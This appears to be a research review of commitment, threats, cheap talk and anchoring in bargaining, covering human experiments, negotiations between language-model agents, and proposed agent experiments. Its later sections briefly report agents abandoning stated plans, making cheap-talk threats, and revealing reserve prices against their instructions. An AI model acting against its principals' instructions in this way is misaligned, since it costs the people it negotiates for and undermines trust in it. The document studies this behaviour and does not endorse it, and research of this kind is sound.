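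In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's (2008) model, players can attempt to commit to a demand at a small cost before they negotiate, or wait and remain flexible. The analysis repeatedly removes any choice that is worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. If attempts always succeed, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one player takes everything, and in the third there is a high chance of conflict. If attempts can fail, the only remaining outcome is that both players attempt to commit to the whole sum, and they clash whenever both attempts succeed.

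The same pattern appears in the worked example when d is 100 and announcing costs 1. If announcements always stick, one player can announce while the other stays silent, or each can announce 98 percent of the time, which ends 96 percent of games in an impasse. If announcements stick 90 percent of the time, a silent player facing an announcement of 100 averages only 5. Announcing as well raises this to 9.5, or 8.5 after the cost. Both therefore announce, and 81 percent of games end in an impasse. The small chance that a commitment fails makes things worse by giving each player a reason to announce even when the other does.

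This result depends on when players commit. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, clashing commitments may be unavoidable when players can attempt them only before negotiations begin and cannot be sure they will hold. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) presents a later model in which commitments wear off at random and flexible players can make new ones. Players still begin with incompatible offers, but unlike players in a one-shot demand game, they agree once one side's commitment has lapsed, so they lose time instead of the whole sum. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly.

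Weak commitments can also be fairly harmless. *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* (Tatur) studies players who are unsure whether they will later be bound or free to compromise. As the power to commit shrinks to zero on both sides, all equilibria approach a generalized version of the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, likewise, the chance of an impasse is only 1 percent when announcements hold a tenth of the time. Commitments therefore do the most damage when they usually hold and the demands behind them are large.

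### What people demand when they cannot back down

These models mostly predict that players who can commit will ask for as much as possible. Chlaß and Miettinen tested this with 288 students in Jena, Germany, who divided €12 in pairs over 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A proposer suggested a division, and a responder set the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

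In the baseline, the proposer could not see the responder's minimum. In a second treatment, the responder first announced a binding minimum. In a third, both players simultaneously announced binding minimums. If these added up to more than €12, an impasse was certain, so this treatment began much like a demand game. If they added up to less, the proposer could still claim what was left.

A responder who cared only about money would commit to €10, leaving the proposer €2, which the proposer could get anyway. A proposer should not commit, since waiting lets them adjust to whatever the responder demands. In practice, no responder committed to €10. When only responders could commit, their demands centered on an equal split, though some asked for more. When both could commit, nearly everyone in both roles eventually asked for €5 or €6.

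Binding announcements also increased agreement. By the final rounds, pairs were about 21 percentage points more likely to agree than in the baseline when responders could commit, and 26 points more likely when both players could. At that stage, almost all pairs in the two commitment treatments reached a deal. One likely reason is that the proposer could see the responder's minimum before making an offer. In the baseline, proposers asked for more than half and responders often turned them down.

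These results count against the prediction that both players will demand everything, at least among students with equal claims and small stakes. They also partly reflect learning. In the treatment where both could commit, the agreement rate rose by about 2 percentage points per round, so impasses were much more common at the start. Players in a one-shot demand game cannot learn from earlier rounds that most others are content with half. Chlaß and Miettinen argue that players moderated their demands because they reciprocate restraint and care about leaving each other similar opportunities. A simpler possible explanation for the simultaneous treatment is that €6 was a focal point that players learned to expect.

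Commitments in this experiment always held. In another, by Chen and colleagues (2024) and described by Chlaß and Miettinen, responders chose both a minimum and the cost they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when this cost was high enough to make the minimum credible, but responders often chose a cost too low to bind them. Responders also behaved much the same whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment, which suggests that the risk of an impasse didn't worry them much. Schelling, by contrast, would have expected a player to back off on seeing the other side firmly committed.

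Hiring a delegate to bargain can also serve as a commitment. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let players in an ultimatum game, where one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, send a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. Chlaß and Miettinen report that this benefited whichever side sent the delegate. Only one side committed at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides send delegates with incompatible instructions.

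### Obstinate partners

A player without a binding device can gain from the possibility that they are stubborn. Suppose that 10 percent of people always ask for 60 and never yield. Flexible players imitate them at first, but in each round half of the flexible players still holding out give in. If an opponent is still asking for 60 after one round, the chance that they are stubborn has risen from 10 to 18 percent. It reaches 31 percent after two rounds and 47 percent after three.

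Suppose the partner can accept 40 or insist on 50, which a stubborn opponent will never grant. Insisting is worse once the chance of stubbornness exceeds 20 percent, so in this illustration the partner should give way after two rounds. Even a small number of stubborn people can therefore make it profitable for everyone else to hold out. Economists call this reputational bargaining. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), Fanning and Kloosterman (2022) and Heggedal and colleagues (2022) have studied it in laboratory experiments.

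Building a reputation for stubbornness takes time, because a player shows it by repeatedly refusing to yield. A single round of announcements before a demand game therefore provides almost no evidence of it. If flexible players also announce 60 when doing so carries no penalty, hearing "60" leaves the probability that the speaker is stubborn at its initial 10 percent. Several rounds of talk could help a player build a reputation, but only if continuing to insist carries some risk, such as running out of time.

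### Verbal threats in an entry game

People sometimes take a threat seriously even when the speaker loses nothing by making it. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, studied a game in which a defender faced eight potential entrants, one after another. Each entrant chose whether to challenge, and a challenged defender then fought or conceded. One third of defenders were strong and preferred to fight. The rest were weak, earning 160 for conceding and 70 for fighting. Entrants could not see which type they faced, but they knew how the defender had responded to earlier challenges.

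Participants first played five repetitions without messages. Then the experimenters let defenders send each entrant a private message saying whether they would fight. Because the messages were private, defenders could not damage their reputation by breaking a threat. Weak and strong defenders both want to scare entrants away, so theory predicts that all defenders will threaten to fight and entrants will ignore the threats. Defenders did threaten 91 percent of the time, but the threats influenced many entrants.

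| Situation | Entrants who challenged: no threat | Entrants who challenged: after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| First entrant | 83% | 38% |
| Second entrant, defender not yet challenged | 100% | 52% |
| Second entrant, defender had fought | 26% | 12% |
| Later entrants, defender had backed down | 95% | 85% |

The evidence is strong for the first two rows. The differences in the last two could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for the same people making many choices. Threats also stopped deterring entrants after the second period, when entrants had better evidence from the defender's past behavior. Tingley and Walter found a similar effect on the speakers. Weak defenders were about 16 percentage points more likely to fight the first entrant after threatening to do so, although this result just misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06). Among defenders who had already backed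 down once, 17 percent fought after making a threat, compared with less than 3 percent without messages.

A threat therefore seems to have committed some speakers even though they faced no penalty for breaking it. Tingley and Walter suggest that people may dislike lying or want to be consistent, or that a threat may show that the defender understands the game. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. It had only 16 people in each role, and the repetitions with messages always followed the silent ones. Entrants' behavior had changed little over the silent repetitions, which makes learning a less likely cause, but reversing the order for some groups would have tested this directly.

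Threats could make fights rarer by deterring entrants, even if they also make defenders more willing to fight. Suppose strong defenders always fight, while weak ones fight the first entrant half the time without a threat and 66 percent of the time after one. With the observed entry rates and one strong defender in three, fights would occur in about 55 percent of first meetings without threats and 29 percent with them.

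Tingley and Walter's result doesn't carry over easily to a demand game in which both sides can threaten, because the entrant in their experiment could not threaten back and could avoid a fight by staying out. If two bargainers each announce 60 and each becomes 16 percentage points more likely to hold to it, clashes should become more common unless the threats also scare people into demanding less. In a simultaneous entry game by Sundali and Seale (2004), players exaggerated how likely they were to enter and others ignored them, so threats may cancel out when everyone can make them.

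Tingley and Walter also describe two bargaining experiments with weaker effects. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) gave one player private information about the sum and found that cheap talk made little difference. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) found that lies and threats improved a player's results in the short run, but that partners later punished liars. A player who makes a threat in a one-shot game can't be punished later, so a listener has less reason to trust the threat.

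### Talk that calms and talk that provokes

Bargainers may also make aggressive demands out of fear that the other side will. In a University of Birmingham doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, Khan (2017) tested two models of this kind by Baliga and Sjöström. In their 2004 model of an arms race, each side privately knows how much it wants to arm. Under what they call the multiplier condition, a few players determined to arm make others arm in self-defense, which makes still others arm, until an arms race is certain. If players can talk first, there is also an equilibrium in which an arms race is very unlikely.

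Khan ran treatments with and without messages, and with and without the multiplier condition. Players chose aggressive strategies less often when they could communicate, even where an arms race was the only outcome the theory allowed without communication. This supports the view that talk can calm players who are aggressive out of fear.

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2012 model, a third party who wants a conflict can send an aggressive message that pushes some players from peaceful to aggressive choices. Khan tested this with a third-party recommendation. In some treatments, more players chose the aggressive strategy with the recommendation than without it, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the recommendation, seen the peaceful option as safe, or cared about equality or the pair's joint payoff.

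These results apply only partly to the demand game because its incentives are different. In the arms-race games, one player's aggression makes the other want to be aggressive too, but in a demand game, a player who expects the other to ask for 60 should ask for 40. An aggressive message should therefore make a listener more cautious, unless the listener reacts out of anger or doubts the message. Reassurance also has less to offer in a demand game, because it removes the motive of a player who arms for protection, as some may, but not that of a player who asks for 60, who usually wants more money.

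### Conditional demands between programs

A bargainer can avoid some of the danger by making a commitment depend on what the other side does. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reviews the theory of commitment games, in which players commit first and act afterward. In a version by Renou (2009), the only commitment a player can make is to limit the actions they will choose from. These one-sided promises cannot produce mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Kalai and colleagues (2010) allowed conditional commitments, such as "I will cooperate if you commit to cooperating."

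Conditional commitments require each side to check the other's commitment, so players have to reveal their strategies or, in work by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), the source code of the programs that act for them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that this may be impractical and that commitments built in different ways may be incompatible.

Suppose two programs can read each other before dividing 100. A natural proposal is for each to lower its demand if their first demands clash. For example, a flexible program might ask for 60 but switch to 40 if the other's demand doesn't leave room for 60, while a firm program asks for 60 regardless.

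| | The other program is firm | The other program is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | 0 each | 60 for the firm program, 40 for the other |
| **Flexible** | 40 for the flexible program, 60 for the other | 40 each |

These are the payoffs of the 60/40 demand game under "take what you bid". Choosing a flexible program is equivalent to asking for 40, and choosing a firm one to asking for 60. The mixed equilibrium is also the same, with clashes in one game out of nine. The players no longer clash when at least one program is flexible, but they now face the same problem in choosing programs that they had in choosing demands.

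The main objection to the proposal is that flexibility rewards an opponent for demanding more. Suppose Player 1 would normally demand 50. Player 1 can instead write a program that demands 60 if Player 2's program would lower its demand after a clash. Player 2 then gets 40 with a flexible program and 50 with a firm demand of 50. Reading Player 1's program first doesn't solve this, because Player 1 could also write it to demand more from anyone who reads it first.

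Player 2 has to weigh this against the risk, r, that Player 1 will ask for 60 no matter what. A firm demand of 50 earns 50(1 − r) on average, while a flexible program earns 40, so Player 2 should stay firm unless r is above 20 percent. A rational player might therefore accept up to a one-in-five chance of getting nothing rather than announce a willingness to give way. Clashes are still not inevitable, since a more cautious player would choose flexibility, and Player 1 might not add the clause.

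A more careful program concedes only if the opponent isn't exploiting its willingness to concede. After a clash, it checks what the opponent would have demanded from an otherwise identical program without the concession clause, and it offers new terms only if that demand matches the actual one. If Player 1 asks for 60 only when Player 2 is flexible, Player 1 loses the concession. However, the check can't detect exploitation by a Player 1 who asks for 60 from everyone because they expect such clauses to be common.

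The new terms don't have to give the opponent what they demanded. The programs could settle for 20 each after a clash, which is better than nothing but worse than an even split. In the worked example with uncertain announcements, settling this way changes how often players take the risk. If each player gets f instead of zero after a clash, the chance of a clash is the square of the smaller of s and (d − 50)/(50 − f).

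For a demand of 60 that usually sticks, a payment of 20 raises the highest chance of a clash from 4 to 11 percent. The average loss rises from 4 to about 6.7 out of 100, even though each clash now wastes only 60. For a demand of 90 with s at 0.7, both players already announced every time, so the payment can't make them announce more often. Clashes stay at 49 percent, and the average loss falls from 49 to about 29. The payment therefore helps most when players are already bargaining as hard as they can.

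A capable program that asks for half may be wrong to expect another to do the same on the assumption that they reason alike. The two can share a theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they notice. Past behavior may also be a poor guide if it comes from games with lower stakes. In the shared-pool experiment, agents running on copies of the same model made incompatible claims more often than mixed pairs did.

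### Firm demands by language-model agents

No published experiment seems to have had language-model agents announce demands publicly or penalized them for lowering a demand they had announced. The threats that some agents made in the shared-pool game were cheap talk, and counting them does not show whether they prevented more clashes than they caused.

The shared-pool game did allow one kind of real commitment, because an agent could submit its final claim early without revealing it. Like Schelling's signed letter before it arrives, such a claim can't force the partner to give way, because the partner doesn't know how much is left.

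A language-model agent also differs from a program that an opponent can read and check, because it may not always follow its instructions. A developer could show the other side an instruction never to accept less than 60, much as Schelling's buyer's agent might show orders that nobody could change in time. But agents in the shared-pool game abandoned a stated plan in 17 percent of rounds. If an instruction to hold firm were about as unreliable, it would resemble an announcement that usually binds the speaker but sometimes fails to. Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model predicts that both sides will attempt to commit in that case.

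An experimenter could test this with a demand game over 100 and a penalty for claiming less than announced. One group would announce demands without a penalty, another would face a penalty of 60, and in a third only one agent could announce. If commitment works as Schelling described, the penalty should raise the speaker's share when one agent announces. It should also make clashes more common when both do, unless the agents settle on equal demands as the students in Jena did. Agents would play only one round so that they could not learn this from experience. Varying the penalty between zero and 60 would show whether they respond to its size or only to the firm wording of the announcement.

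## Opening proposals as anchors

An opening such as "I was thinking of 70 for me" commits nobody, but it may still change what both players write down through anchoring, the pull of an early number on later ones. A commitment works by giving a player something to lose by backing down. An anchor works by influencing people's judgment of what is reasonable or likely, so even a randomly drawn number that commits nobody can act as one.

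*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) describes the two leading explanations of this pull. One is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon, once they reach something plausible. The other is selective accessibility, in which the number brings to mind reasons that support it, so that a buyer who hears a high price for a house thinks of its large garden. Both explanations suit a sale in which nobody is sure what the object is worth. In the demand game, both players know there is 100 to divide, so an anchor can shift only what a player expects the other to ask for or what the player thinks is a reasonable share.

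### Two pulls on two demands

Whether an anchor prevents clashes depends on how far it moves each side's demand. Suppose two players dividing 100 would each demand 50 without talking, and one opens by proposing 70 for themselves and 30 for the other. The speaker's demand moves a fraction s of the way from 50 to 70, and the listener's moves a fraction l of the way from 50 to 30, so their demands total 100 + 20(s − l). If both demands move by the same amount, they still total 100, and the speaker gets the larger share. If the speaker's demand moves more, the demands clash. If the listener's moves more, some of the money goes unclaimed.

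Now suppose both players open, one proposing to take a and the other proposing to take b. If the two pulls simply add up, the total they ask for is

100 + (s − l)(a + b − 100).

Openings of 60 and 40 add up to 100, so the demands are compatible whatever the values of s and l. Two openings of 70 exceed 100 by 40, and the resulting demands exceed it by 40(s − l). If s is 0.5 and l is 0.3, each player demands 54, and the total exceeds 100 by 8, compared with 4 if only one player had opened at 70. Incompatible openings therefore lead to incompatible demands when people are more attached to their own number than to the other side's (s > l), which seems likely.

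This illustration leaves out the variation between pairs. Suppose the total a pair asks for is normally distributed, with an average of 95 and a standard deviation of 10. About 31 percent of pairs would then clash. A shared anchor that kept the average at 95 but halved the standard deviation would cut this to about 16 percent.

Most experiments on anchoring let people haggle until they settle on one price. That price doesn't show which side the opening number influenced more, and in a demand game that difference determines whether the two demands are compatible.

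### First offers between people

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which the side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better outcome. First offers also strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that contradicted the offer, such as the opener's alternatives, the worst price the opener would accept, or its own target. In a demand game between players in identical positions, the obvious target is 50, and a listener who already has it in mind may be hard to anchor.

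Petrowsky and colleagues combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In this table, a negative number means a worse result for the person who made the offer.

| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms: moving first or second | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 28 |
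| Terms: ambitious or moderate first offer | 1.14 | 0.73 to 1.55 | 38 |
| Reaching a deal after an ambitious first offer | −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 | 7 |
| Other side's satisfaction after an ambitious first offer | −0.40 | −0.53 to −0.26 | 15 |

The advantage of simply moving first is the least certain of these results. Journals are more likely to publish positive findings, and when Petrowsky and colleagues corrected for this, three of their methods gave estimates near zero (between −0.13 and 0.10) and a fourth gave 0.32. The effect of an ambitious offer on the terms was more robust to these corrections, although two methods reduced it to 0.56 and 0.32. None of the seven methods found publication bias in the results on impasses.

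The impasse result matters most for the demand game, but it is based on only 13 effects. By a standard conversion, a g of −0.42 means that an ambitious opening roughly doubles the odds of failure, which would raise an impasse rate of 10 percent to about 19 percent. All seven studies involved a single issue, as the demand game does. But their impasses happened because someone rejected an offer they could see, whereas players in a demand game make incompatible claims without seeing each other's.

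Petrowsky and colleagues note that researchers have often dropped impasses from their results, which can make ambitious openings look better than they are. Suppose a moderate opening leads to a deal 90 percent of the time and earns the speaker 50 per deal, while an ambitious one leads to a deal 70 percent of the time and earns 60 per deal. The ambitious opening earns 10 more per completed deal, but if an impasse earns nothing, it averages 42 over all negotiations and the moderate one averages 45. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023) examines this trade-off between better terms and a higher risk of impasse in 26 million eBay negotiations.

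#### Anger and impasse

Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, with 2,121 participants. In one, participants acted as buyers of a pharmaceutical plant who could pay at most $25 million. The seller's opening price was preset at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Buyers who faced higher opening prices made higher counteroffers but also thought the talks were more likely to fail. Anger at the offer and dislike of the seller largely accounted for this pessimism.

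The design exaggerates the danger, because three of the four openings were above what the buyer could pay. A buyer with a limit of $25 million who hears $36 million has good reason to expect failure, even without being angry. In a demand game with a fallback of zero, a listener who hears "80" can still gain by asking for 20, but anger could make them ask for 50, which would leave both with nothing.

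These experiments gave little support to the two standard explanations of anchoring. Buyers who heard higher openings reported thinking less, rather than more, about the plant's benefits, and felt they had moved further from the seller's number. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that buyers did adjust by more dollars from extreme offers, though still not enough, and that annoyance may have kept them from thinking about the plant's benefits. The opening numbers clearly affected the counteroffers, but the reason is still unknown.

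### Asking prices that bind nobody

Most first offers in these studies are ones the other side could accept, but an asking price that the seller is free to ignore is closer to cheap talk. Onderstal, Shalvi and Soraperra (2023), in *Competition modulates buyers' reaction to sellers' cheap talk*, tested such prices with 246 participants at the University of Amsterdam. In each of 25 rounds, a seller had a private cost between 0 and 100,000 points, and each buyer had a private value between 50,000 and 150,000. In some groups, the seller posted a non-binding price request. The buyer then made one bid, which the seller accepted or rejected. Other groups had two competing buyers.

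A request that was 1,000 points higher went with a bid about 300 points higher when there was one buyer, and about 130 points higher when there were two. Unlike most studies of anchoring, this one also reported how often people reached a deal:

| | No request possible | Request possible |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Two buyers | 86.6% | 88.2% |

Letting sellers request a price made almost no difference to the number of deals overall, but it did help when there was little to gain from trading. With one buyer, when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by less than 20,000 points, the share of pairs that reached a deal rose from about 19 to 36 percent. The increase with two buyers was only marginally significant. These comparisons don't test whether high requests lead to fewer deals than low ones.

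The requests also carried information. With one buyer, sellers asked for about 390 points more for every extra 1,000 points of cost, so a buyer who bid more after a high request may have been reasonably inferring that the seller's cost was high. De Haan and Linde (2022), in *Adversarial Anchoring*, tried to separate this kind of inference from anchoring. According to Onderstal and colleagues, they found that a randomly drawn number moved offers about as much as one the other bargainer had chosen. Because a random number carries no information about cost, this is better evidence of anchoring in the strict sense.

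Sellers in Amsterdam didn't have to stick to their requests, because they saw the bid before deciding, and they made the profitable choice almost 98 percent of the time. In a demand game, the speaker would have to enter a claim without seeing the listener's. Suppose, borrowing the figure of 300 points per 1,000, that the listener moves 30 percent of the way from an even split toward the speaker's proposal, while the speaker claims the full amount proposed. After an opening of 70 out of 100, the speaker claims 70 and the listener claims 44. These claims are incompatible, and the speaker can't adjust to the listener's claim the way a seller could respond to a bid.

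Non-binding requests can also backfire. Onderstal and colleagues describe a 2003 ultimatum game experiment by Rankin in which the player receiving the offer could first ask for a minimum amount. Higher requests went with higher offers, as anchoring predicts. But offers were lower on average, and were rejected more often, than in the game without requests.

### Opening numbers between language-model agents

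Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents haggle over 161 products from an online marketplace. In the main runs, both agents used the same model, and each condition had 322 negotiations. In one condition, the experimenters told the seller to open above its target price, without saying how far above. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table shows the average final price, calculated from the published utilities, on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 100 is the seller's.

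| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73 | 99 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 56 | 94 | 85 |
| Llama 3 | 41 | 85 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69 | 97 | 83 |

With every model, the instruction moved the price most of the way to the seller's target, and a warning only partly reduced this effect. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, resisted somewhat better as buyers. With QwQ, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5, the instruction raised the price by about 18 points instead of 29, and not at all when QwQ had been warned. Without a warning, o1 did no better than GPT-4o, but with a warning it cut the increase from about 22 points to 14.

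An instruction to open high may make an agent bargain harder after its first offer. In one published negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150 without the instruction. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, because the seller also conceded less. Anchoring of the buyer alone is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

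GPT-4o buyers reported greater satisfaction in 32 of 50 sampled negotiations in which the seller had opened high, even though they paid more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers saw the seller's concessions as a success. But people tend to be less satisfied after an ambitious first offer, and some get angry. If agents don't retaliate, extreme openings may cause fewer impasses between them than between people. However, the study focuses on prices and satisfaction, and its main results don't include how often talks broke down.

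#### Knowing the partner's preferences

An agent might rely on the opening number only because it knows little else. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* with agents that negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, color and warranty. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Each agent had private weights for the importance of each term, and in some conditions one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

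Informed agents used the summary in their reasoning and usually described the other side's priorities correctly, but they did not profit from it. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's average payoff rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.044. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return.

In the 123 negotiations that ended with the sale of a sedan, the final price had little to do with how much either agent cared about price, but it closely followed the first price proposed. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring followed by small adjustments. The experimenters did not assign opening prices at random, so something else, such as which side spoke first, could have influenced both prices. Still, if opening prices had strongly reflected how much agents cared about price, final prices should have done so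 too. The opening prices therefore seem to have been fairly arbitrary, as anchors in an experiment should be.

When both agents were informed and had to plan each offer by first stating what they would give and what they wanted in return, their agreements were no more efficient, and the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent. In the main experiment, between 12 and 22 percent of negotiations failed, depending on who had information. Cosentino and colleagues don't break these failures down by opening price, so it's unclear whether high openings caused them.

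#### Haggling over a house

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis*, compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated over the same house in an earlier experiment. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Both saw an asking price of $240,000. Each model played 100 negotiations against itself. These are the results when the parties could write freely, in thousands of dollars:

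| | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Median deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.5 | 229.5 | 230.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 225.0 | 228.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 225.0 | 227.5 | 228.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 227.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 225.0 | 226.5 | 226.3 |

People split the $10,000 at stake equally. The model buyers' anchors were all at the seller's minimum, and two of the four models also settled there, which gave the buyer the full $10,000. Sellers on three of the models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, which may explain how buyers arrived at it. Both sides saw the asking price first, yet most deals closed at the opposite end of the range, so agents don't simply follow the first number they see.

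Each side's anchor here is the central value of a curve that Shah and colleagues fitted to that side's offers, which is not quite the same as its first offer. It is a rough measure of where each side started, since the median deal for GPT-4.1 nano is higher than both anchors.

The same curves give an index of how each party conceded, which is near 0 for steady concessions and near 1 when nearly all the movement came in a short burst. Human buyers scored 0.64, while model buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39. Model sellers scored between 0.56 and 0.74, much closer to the human sellers' 0.72. Agents cannot concede gradually in a game with one simultaneous claim, so these patterns may matter less there than where each agent starts.

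Shah and colleagues also varied the strength of the parties' alternatives and the time pressure on them. With full information about the house, GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, whichever side was stronger. In a demand game with an outside option, an agent that ignores its alternatives may accept less than it could get by walking away. The published results give median prices, not the share of negotiations that failed.

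### Testing anchors in the demand game

Opening numbers influence the final terms among both people and language-model agents. Ambitious openings by human negotiators also seem to lead to more impasses when the other side can refuse. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the opening number and counted incompatible simultaneous demands. In the shared-pool game, agents sometimes followed an early proposal exactly and often repeated a poor division, but the agents wrote those proposals themselves.

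Among experiments with people, sealed-bid double auctions come closest to this setting, because both sides name a price at once. Onderstal and colleagues cite work by Radner and Schotter (1989) and by Valley and colleagues (2002) in which pairs closed more of the profitable deals when they could talk first. In the 2002 study, traders told each other their true values and then agreed on one price for both to name. These studies are evidence that talking helps, but they don't isolate the effect of a high or low opening number.

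A direct test would use a one-round demand game over 100 with known payoffs, in which the experimenter draws the opening numbers at random. Several treatments would separate anchoring from coordination:

| Treatment | What the agents see |
|---|---|
| No number | Only the rules |
| Private number | One agent sees a randomly drawn division and knows that the other doesn't |
| Public number | Both see the same randomly drawn division |
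| One opening | One agent sends a division that the experimenter drew for it |
| Two openings | Both agents send such divisions at the same time |

A number that only one agent sees can't help the pair coordinate, so any change in that agent's demand comes from anchoring alone. A number that both see can also serve as a focal point. If incompatible demands become less common when both agents see the number but not when only one does, the number works by leading both agents to expect the same division, not by distorting their judgment.

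The treatments with openings would measure s and l directly, as the change in each side's demand for every extra point in the speaker's proposal. If the two demands move by the same amount in opposite directions, a single high opening would cost the listener money without causing a clash. If agents hold to their own numbers more than they yield to the other's, clashes should increase with the amount by which two openings exceed 100. Experimenters should record unclaimed money as well as clashes. They would need about 200 games per treatment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in clashes from 10 to 20 percent.
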